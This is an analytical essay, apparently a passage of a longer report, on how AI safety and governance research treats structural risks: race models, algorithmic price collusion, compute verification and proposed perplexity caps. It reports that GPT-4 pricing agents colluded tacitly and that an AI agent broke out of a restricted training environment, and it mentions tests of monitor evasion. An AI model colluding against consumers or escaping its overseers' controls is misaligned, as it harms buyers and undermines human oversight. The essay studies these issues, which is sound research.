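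The survey provides little evidence about structural risk outside the laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and work on social factors, and chose areas that concern a model or its immediate surroundings. Of the 43 people who described their backgrounds, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% named public policy. Respondents gave high ratings to research on interacting AI systems, which an engineer can build and test, and not to research on competition between companies or states. The claim that technical people see no way to make progress looks wrong for that narrower part of structural risk.

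### Whose judgment the field hears

A field can also settle on a few problems because its members talk mostly to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often share offices and friends. Much of the money comes from people connected to effective altruism, and Coefficient Giving alone had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, concluded that research gathers in a few small clusters instead of covering a wide range of approaches.

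The best example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and related funders. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more ordinary explanation: students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work.

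People joined where there were already mentors and money, which is close to how the theory of endogenous tractability predicts a topic will grow. But Google DeepMind reduced its commitment even though it had experienced researchers in the area, which shows that popularity can't keep a problem looking tractable forever.

Insularity has advantages. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Neither was talking about structural risk, but a habit of hiring familiar people makes a technical group less likely to employ an economist or a specialist in arms control. Krueger reported in 2023 that one reason researchers gave for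 not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Such researchers wouldn't easily learn of outsiders' useful ideas about markets or treaties.

### People who changed their minds

MIRI, which in 2013 preferred mathematics to strategic research, is the clearest case of an organization that moved from technical work to advocacy. The headcount lists 10 people in its technical entry, which ends in 2024, and 5 in a new advocacy entry, which begins that year. MIRI explained in its strategy update that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It also thought the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss that danger, so governments might now agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people.

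MIRI changed its view of which work was tractable before it moved from alignment research to policy. It had already decided in 2020 that its main line of technical research had largely failed, and it became more hopeful about policy because of outside events, not because it had spent several years on policy and found it easier than expected. In the simplest version of the theory, people find whatever they have been working on tractable, so MIRI should have been among the last to leave alignment.

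Years of work on alignment had brought MIRI too little success, so its long experience affected its view of the field in the opposite direction from the one the theory emphasizes. MIRI had no such record in policy, so its hope there was a guess. An organization can also change direction by changing its staff, so the move to policy doesn't show that MIRI's mathematicians came to find politics tractable.

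Krueger, by contrast, stayed a technical researcher and asked his colleagues to change their work. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he argued that nearly all the technical work people discuss aims at making systems safe directly, and that researchers should do far more to support governance. His reasons are about incentives. For example, a decision that involves people may take weeks where an AI system would take milliseconds, and a company that accepts the delay bears all of the disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit.

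He also described a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, so its owner has a strong reason to release it. Suppose a system would earn its owner $1 billion and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The owner might well accept that risk, but if thousands of others make the same choice, the danger to humanity becomes large. Better alignment research gets a developer past this stage only if it goes far enough, and partial progress may lead to more dangerous deployments.

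Krueger had held the core of this view for years. He wrote about the multi/multi case with Critch in 2020, and called one of the slides in his talk very old. So there is no sign that work on governance tools changed his estimate of how tractable they are. He argues that the structural problem is important and that alignment won't solve it. He was gloomy about tractability, noting that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years without the world solving it, and that researchers don't even agree about AI safety yet. He thought other people had useful skills, especially those who study fairness, accountability and ethics in AI, but said that nobody in the safety community understood that group well, as far as he could tell.

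### Faster progress and a political opening

Neither case shows that someone's judgment of tractability changed after they moved. A simpler explanation is that AI improved quickly, politicians noticed, and people responded. The organizations in the headcount fit this well. Of the 45 non-technical ones, 20 date from 2023 or later, and those 20 employ about 195 of the 489 people on that list. About 85 of the 195 work for the European AI Office or the British and American government institutes, which governments chose to create.

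But the technical side grew in the same way. Of its 70 entries, 30 (43%) date from 2023 or later, compared with 44% of the non-technical organizations. If a political opening had mainly drawn people out of technical work, a larger share of governance organizations than technical ones should be new. It seems more likely that rising interest in AI led to growth in both. Such lists mostly omit old organizations that closed, which exaggerates recent growth, but probably on both sides.

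This explanation accounts for how much the field grew and for MIRI's timing, but less well for where the new technical people went. Hundreds of researchers joined after 2022, when companies were openly racing each other, but the groups classified under multi-agent alignment or lock-in still had only 13 people in 2025. Newcomers would produce that pattern if they followed the existing mentors, jobs and grants. They would also produce it if they correctly judged multi-agent problems to be hopeless, but the specialists who know those problems best gave them some of the higher tractability scores.

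## Experiments and technical tools applied to markets, bargaining and races

Results are better evidence of what technical work could achieve than specialists' ratings, which are opinions. Reducing a structural risk involves three jobs. Someone has to diagnose the problem by showing how choices that make sense for each actor add up to harm. Someone may then build a tool that institutions could use, such as a way to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Finally, someone has to persuade institutions to adopt it. Technical skill may help a great deal with diagnosis and hardly at all with adoption, so the claim that it can do little about markets and politics needs to be tested separately for each job.

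### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. If μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety level does.

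The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

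se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, where n is the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ and e both equal 1, this chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

No team wants a disaster, but each can do little to prevent one alone. In the two-team case, if one team switches to complete safety and the other stays at a safety level of 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%. This situation closely fits the definition of structural risk, and the model measures how much of the danger one actor can remove.

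Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
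| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous in this model. Less obviously, so can public information about each team's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes only 30% of full precautions, because if it took more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A leader that can't see how close its rival is has less reason to cut precautions.

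Based on their model, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research toward kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage. The last is a job for technical researchers.

The model is very simple. The teams choose once, they all dislike each other equally, and they know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. Nobody has estimated μ or e for real companies. Fear of catastrophe deters less in a later model, presented in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). There, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter the players if all of them would suffer it and the winner gains a large advantage. Staying out of the race doesn't protect anyone if a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway.

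These models show that mathematics can help diagnose a race, but the mathematics is ordinary game theory that an economist could have done, so they don't show that machine learning can help.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Experiments on pricing need machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how well each action works in each situation. In the basic version, two firms chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

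Each product cost 1 to make. Two firms that each maximize their own profit in a single round would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is a firm's average profit, π_N its profit under competition and π_M its profit under monopoly. Zero means full competition and 1 means full collusion. The programs reached about 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

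High prices could mean only that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish cheating, which is how human cartels hold together.

Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than would be practical for most real firms. Language models need far fewer. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave pricing decisions to agents built on GPT-4, which saw past prices and profits and wrote plans for later use. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Adding a remark that lower prices usually sell more units brought prices down,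 but not to the competitive level. The agents' plans often included concerns about price wars, and when the researchers inserted such concerns into the plans, the agents charged more. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied a real market, German gas stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. That suggests the software weakened competition and didn't merely help each station understand its customers. The harm came from the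 interaction between stations, so customers couldn't attribute it to any single one.

The same methods can test remedies. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) simulated an online marketplace that shows products to more customers when their sellers cut prices. Such rules could benefit consumers even with Q-learning sellers, though the platform might have to consider past behavior and treat sellers unequally. This is a remedy for a structural problem in the strict sense, because it changes every seller's incentives at once. It is also evidence, at least in simulation, against the claim that technical methods have nothing to offer here.

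The law is harder to change. American antitrust law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, and two programs may arrive at high prices independently, without any agreement. Experiments can demonstrate this gap in the law, but closing it requires legislators or courts. Most of the people who did this work were economists. Their success shows that technical methods can help with the problem, and it weakens the case that alignment researchers in particular should have supplied those methods.

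### A machine that helps people agree

Google DeepMind has experimented with applying machine learning to political disagreement, which looks less suited to it than prices do. Its "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses a language model to mediate a discussion (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

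Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question of British public policy. The system drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winning statement. The members criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one comparison, a randomly chosen participant wrote a statement for each group, and the others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. People's views had often moved closer together after deliberating. The successful statements included minority objections as well as the majority's opinion. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly drawn to represent the British population.

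A 56% to 44% preference over an amateur mediator is modest, and a professional might have done better. The system doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. More importantly, the participants had nothing at stake in the outcome. Rival AI companies could all sincerely endorse a statement in favor of slowing down, and each would still gain by not slowing down. Mediation helps people find out what they could agree on, but it helps much less when they already know and don't trust each other.

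Still, the voting rule comes from computational social choice. Critch rated that area highly in 2020, though Christiano thought it had little to do with improving institutions. Google DeepMind published these results only months before it left structural risk out of its safety strategy.

### Checking promises about computing power

Tools that expose cheating are useful where distrust is the obstacle. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes three ways technical work could help governance: identifying where intervention is needed, informing the choice of intervention, and creating new options, for example by making a rule enforceable. The paper sorts open problems by what a regulator must be able to do, such as assess a system, gain access to it or verify a claim about it, and by whether the object is data, computing power, a model or its deployment.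 For many of these problems, researchers have only early prototypes or ideas.

Computing power attracts much of the attention because advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to enforce rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against that record, partly by repeating pieces of the training. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

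Sampling makes this less work than it sounds. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 1% of a country's chips. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one of them took part is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But the inspectors must know about all the chips, and the owner must be unable to forge the snapshots, which are problems of hardware security and diplomacy that statistics can't solve.

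Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more recent scheme that targets the overall speed of research. Companies would log every use of their chips, let auditors check the logs, and then shift computing power from making AI more capable to other uses. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%.

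Dean and Larsen admit that simple logging wouldn't be robust enough, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional checks could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that declared 20% could be using as much as 26%, still far below 66%. This is a prediction, though, and no company has yet tried to defeat the scheme. Someone must also decide what counts as capabilities research, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might help safety and sales equally.

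### Two laboratories argue about a speed limit

In late 2026, senior scientists at two competing companies began to argue publicly about how to slow their own race. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but the essay didn't settle what anyone should measure.

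OpenAI's chief scientist made a specific suggestion on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it, then for N pieces

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Better predictions lower both numbers. Developers measure both after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

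Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI systems. OpenAI also published its own figures, which use the logarithmic scale. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score less than 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

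Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argued that shared rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is the problem described in *Racing to the Precipice*, and OpenAI is one of the companies in the race. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

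Anthropic answered on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, objected to using loss alone as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his evidence included OpenAI's own models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

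| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

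Such a cap might slow progress to about half its current speed, based on Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall, a ratio of about half with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov didn't know whether the result would carry over to the leading companies, especially once a cap made other improvements the only way forward. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in about a year at the same loss, over three times Ivanov's rate, though the two indexes may not use quite the same scale. Much of that gain came from the arrival of reasoning models, which happened before Ivanov's sample begins. A cap might therefore halve the rate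 of steady progress but do little to slow the gains from the next change of method.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but might miss subtler ones. A cap would also let companies store up better training methods without using them, so progress could jump if the cap ended or someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because time gained now is valuable and companies could improve a flawed standard later.

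Kaplan's alternative combined a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The combination would be harder to game than a single number but harder to agree on, since each part needs its own threshold.

Kaplan also wrote in the post that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. This makes limits harder to enforce from outside, because training runs that need fewer chips are easier to hide. In the sampling example above, an inspection of 300 chips would miss a forbidden run about three times out of four if the run used 0.1% of the chips instead of 1%.

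### Measurement without an agreement

None of this work has changed an institution by itself. The pricing experiments haven't closed the gap in antitrust law, the Habermas Machine hasn't settled a real dispute between rivals, and no treaty relies on Shavit's snapshots. Even the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which involved people with the power to act, hadn't produced a shared limit by early December.

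The two companies did act separately. OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, according to the statement Constantin reports. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Both companies gave up development time, but in the race model a team that slows down alone reduces the danger only slightly, and these steps did not bind any other developer.

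One argument for this technical work is that institutions can't act on what they can't measure or verify. A court can't enforce a law requiring companies to slow down unless it can tell whether they have. Seismology provided this kind of verification for the nuclear test ban. Critch argued in 2020 that research also makes demands for regulation more credible by showing how companies could meet them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes testing, auditing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI improving itself, all of which require technical work that is unfinished.

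This reply shows that some remedies require measurement, but not that measurement will bring them about. Governments can measure carbon emissions fairly well and still struggle to agree on cuts. Measurement may even do harm if no agreement follows. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such openness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions. They also noted that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement requires. OpenAI's disclosure is therefore worthwhile mainly if it leads to a limit.

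In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Technical skill can help detect such a bias in a proposed measure, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows, but it can't make a company neutral about the choice.

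Even so, Anthropic published its loss curves, which laboratories rarely share, within two weeks of OpenAI's and explicitly in return. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued that a developer is badly placed to create new norms, but here the chief scientists of two developers were trying to create one. They could do so because they held data that their rivals wanted to see, which a university researcher capable of writing the same equations would not have had.

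## What AI governance researchers did with structural risk

Technical researchers who leave structural risk to AI governance are relying on governance researchers to study it. In 2018, some governance researchers clearly intended to. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out a research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford and now an independent institute called GovAI. Dafoe accepts the division of labor and assigns the technical questions of how to build AI to the field of AI safety.

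### The promise

Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. Lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. Great powers could start a nuclear war by accident, or on purpose because AI was about to shift the balance of power against them. Developers could build superhuman systems that don't share human values, which Dafoe thought much more likely if companies and countries were racing. Even if the world avoided all three, competition could slowly erode what people care about, because each actor must repeatedly choose between its values and staying competitive. A newspaper might value careful reporting, for example, but replace its reporters with a cheaper AI system because its rivals already have, and then face a similar choice the next year.

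War and value erosion are structural risks in the strict sense. Misalignment is partly structural because the AI race contributes to it, and totalitarianism combines structural risk with misuse, since a dictator intends the harm. Dafoe treated all four as externalities and thought good institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them.

The agenda compares the field to planning a city, where some people study the price and strength of steel, some study how residents and businesses might get in each other's way, and some draw the ideal plan. Politics, the second job, covers surveillance, unemployment, trade and arms races, but the agenda has only about 14 pages on it, compared with about 19 on the technical landscape.

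Dafoe's advice on choosing questions also favored technical ones, probably unintentionally. He thought a question was more likely to be tractable if the researcher had a well-defined strategy for it, if it could stand alone, or if it came down to a fact someone could establish. A young researcher who follows this advice will tend to study whether a certain test detects a model's skill in virology, which meets all three conditions, rather than whether AI makes war between the United States and China more likely, which depends on satellites, submarines, trade and what each government believes about the other.

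Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020) argued more fully that the field should be broad. People who expect one machine far more intelligent than humans have good reason to concentrate on the few laboratories that might build it. If AI instead arrives as many interacting systems, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the danger is spread over more scenarios and existing institutions matter more. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person for these. Dafoe therefore wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking.

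In the essay, Dafoe also warned against judging the field by its papers. He estimated that about 80% of the value of governance research came from things other than the written answers, such as trained people, contacts and experts whom officials trust. He thought that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that the people who had tried to write it would be better prepared. If he was right, the promise is harder to check, because a field can train many experts who then spend their time on other risks.

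Dafoe thought technical people could work on structural risk. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the essay, Shah mentions that Dafoe was organizing a workshop on cooperative AI (how AI systems can work together) to tackle some of these issues. Dafoe also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours, before becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

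### Few people and no agreed goals

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, names limited "strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck and cites Luke Muehlhauser, who led governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the main funder. The grant program had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good ways to spend its money, and by 2021, a year after Dafoe's essay, Muehlhauser saw three obstacles.

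The first was a shortage of people. The program prioritized the very long-term future, a view called longtermism. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world shared it. Far fewer also had the skills for governance, so most of the grants went to people who didn't hold this view and might never have heard of it.

The second was disagreement about intermediate goals, which are nearer-term aims, such as passing a particular regulation, that should improve the long-run outcome. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He thought there might, if anything, be less agreement than a few years earlier.

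The third obstacle was that it was hard to define projects that would clarify these goals and that an outsider could carry out.

Each obstacle makes the others worse. Suppose a foundation wants an economist to study races between AI developers. An economist who doesn't share its outlook needs a precise question, perhaps whether a merger between two developers would make them more careful. To choose that question, the foundation has to know whether mergers are a goal worth considering. That takes research by people who already think about the long-run outcome, and there are very few of them. Without a precise question, the economist stays away, so the group remains small and the goals remain unclear.

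Endogenous tractability was also a problem within governance. MIRI had made a similar complaint about strategic research in 2013, when it chose to work on mathematics instead. The funder of much of the governance field was stuck at the same early step of turning a vague danger into questions that a newcomer could take up, and the reason wasn't a lack of political training. The technical researchers who left structural risk to governance could reasonably have assumed that people there knew how to start on it.

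Because the goals were so unclear, Muehlhauser suggested that newcomers put extra weight on gaining skills and credibility, in government or at a leading AI company, so that they would be well placed when the crucial decisions came. This advice is sensible for one person and fits Dafoe's view of how the field creates value, but it postpones the research that would make the goals clearer, so it may have prolonged the problem. One reader objected that hardly anyone had tried the obvious methods, such as listing the plausible goals or running scenario exercises, which the reader expected to work reasonably well.

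Rethink Priorities used the first of those methods in a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy. In October and November 2022 it asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 responded. The results are in a separate folder with a policy on sharing them, and the public announcement includes neither the list of goals nor their ratings. The survey therefore adds little public evidence on whether specialists favored structural goals over others. The length of the list does fit Muehlhauser's picture of a field with many candidate goals and no short list. A co-author later cautioned that the survey came just before ChatGPT, which opened political opportunities that respondents couldn't have had in mind.

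Some of the deepest disagreements were about structural risk itself. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) listed 14 approaches and left a fifteenth entry open for any the list had missed. A "partisan" strategy picks one careful developer and helps it win the race. A "coalitional" strategy builds a joint program so that there is no race, and a "containing" strategy tries to delay or prevent the most advanced AI. Maas thought a mixture was wise under uncertainty but admitted that some approaches work against each other. Maas also considered containment relatively underexplored. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* argues that the field should decide what it is trying to achieve, not only what to avoid. It cites the early nuclear age as a precedent, when people proposed both an international moratorium and a monopoly enforced by one country.

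### Counting the research

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a manually compiled record of 323 events in the field, shows governance grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But its yearly figures omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That grant was larger than the governance totals for the other years combined, so funding grew much less steadily than the two end points suggest. The *Genealogy* also finds that governance funding outpaced governance publications, as one would expect if funders were paying for people more than for papers.

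None of the available counts sorts publications by whether they concern structural risk. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the number of academic papers on AI governance at more than 8,000 and sorts them by its own dimensions of governance. LawAI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, groups research by purpose, such as clarifying a problem or identifying options for dealing with it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closer, finding that only 4% of papers from companies and 6% from universities deal with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, and that most of the companies' research studies a model's performance apart from its uses. But it counts safety and reliability research as governance, and papers on misinformation or medical errors can concern misuse or accidents rather than structural risk.

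In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania at Harvard counted papers on how to test AI systems that governments use in diplomacy, sanctions, crises and war, a subject close to Dafoe's concerns. If several foreign ministries rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same crisis, and states have good reason to hide what they use. Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, nearly all of them papers, mainly by title and abstract. They judged the 1,370 most promising with help from a language model and found only 12 papers directly on the subject.

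They also checked 500 of the records their search had rejected and found no relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, up to about 0.6% of the rejected records, or around 470 papers, could still be relevant. The true number could therefore be much higher than 12 and still be less than 1% of the literature searched. The count also covers only papers on testing AI for use in foreign policy, so it would exclude a historian's article on AI and nuclear deterrence.

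The output of particular institutes is more informative, and GovAI is the fairest test because Dafoe was its founding director and wrote its agenda. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 22 pieces of research, which the table below sorts by subject. The sorting is this report's own, and a few pieces could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Pieces of research in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Rules for AI developers, including thresholds based on computing power | 5 |
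| AI agents: labels, incidents and shared infrastructure | 4 |
| Developers' safety practices and risk thresholds | 3 |
| Biological and chemical misuse | 3 |
| Labor and productivity | 3 |
| Exports and data centers | 2 |
| Competition between developers | 1 |
| Public opinion | 1 |
| Dictatorship, concentrated power or war between states | 0 |

Half of the pieces concern rules for developers, their safety practices or misuse. The piece on competition examines safety policies that let a company relax its precautions when a rival releases a dangerous model, a small-scale example of the race between developers. The work on agents is also partly structural because GovAI proposes shared systems, similar to internet protocols, to trace and shape how agents interact. None of the pieces covers totalitarianism or great-power war, the subjects at the front of the 2018 agenda.

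GovAI planned to broaden its work in 2026 to include the automation of AI research and governments' use of AI for military and other purposes. But most of its planned publications on specific threats were about misuse: attacks on the electrical grid, cybercrime, computer worms, chemical weapons and explosives.

By a strict count, 1 of the 22 pieces was about a structural risk. A more generous count would include the three on labor and two of those on agents, for a total of 6. If the 500 or so people in non-technical AI safety work divided their time in the same way, about 23 to 136 of them would be working on structural risk. Under the earlier calculation, the other problems technical researchers work on would then have to be about 4 to 17 times as tractable as structural risk to justify their choice. However, one institute is a poor sample of the field, and the government institutes that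 test models probably spend even less of their time on incentives.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed six items between January 14 and February 12, 2025, and cooperation among rivals was a much larger part of this short list than of GovAI's work for the year. One item proposed topics for dialogue between the United States and China, one was about the future of the international AI summits, and one was about lessons from aviation and nuclear power for voluntary industry initiatives. Two others were about who should develop evaluations and about making models forget what they have learned. LawAI, a legal institute, works more on the powers of a single government. Its policy work, which includes *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, covers insurance and the existing American laws that officials could use to track and license advanced models.

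### Why so much of the work concerned developers

Governance researchers may have worked on evaluations and thresholds because they could agree about them. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and *New Survey* reports overwhelming support for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and restrictions on use. Each of these is something one company does with one model. Anyone who wants to publish something useful, or fund it safely, will prefer studying such practices to studying whether to help a careful developer win the race.

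Demand from institutions had a similar effect. GovAI's mission is to help decision-makers, and it received a growing number of requests from companies writing their safety policies and from governments writing rules. Officials ask about what they are responsible for, and nobody is responsible for the race as a whole, so nobody commissions a report on it. GovAI expected much of its 2026 research on risk management to cover how companies can comply with new requirements in California, New York and the European Union, so legislation already passed was helping to set the research agenda.

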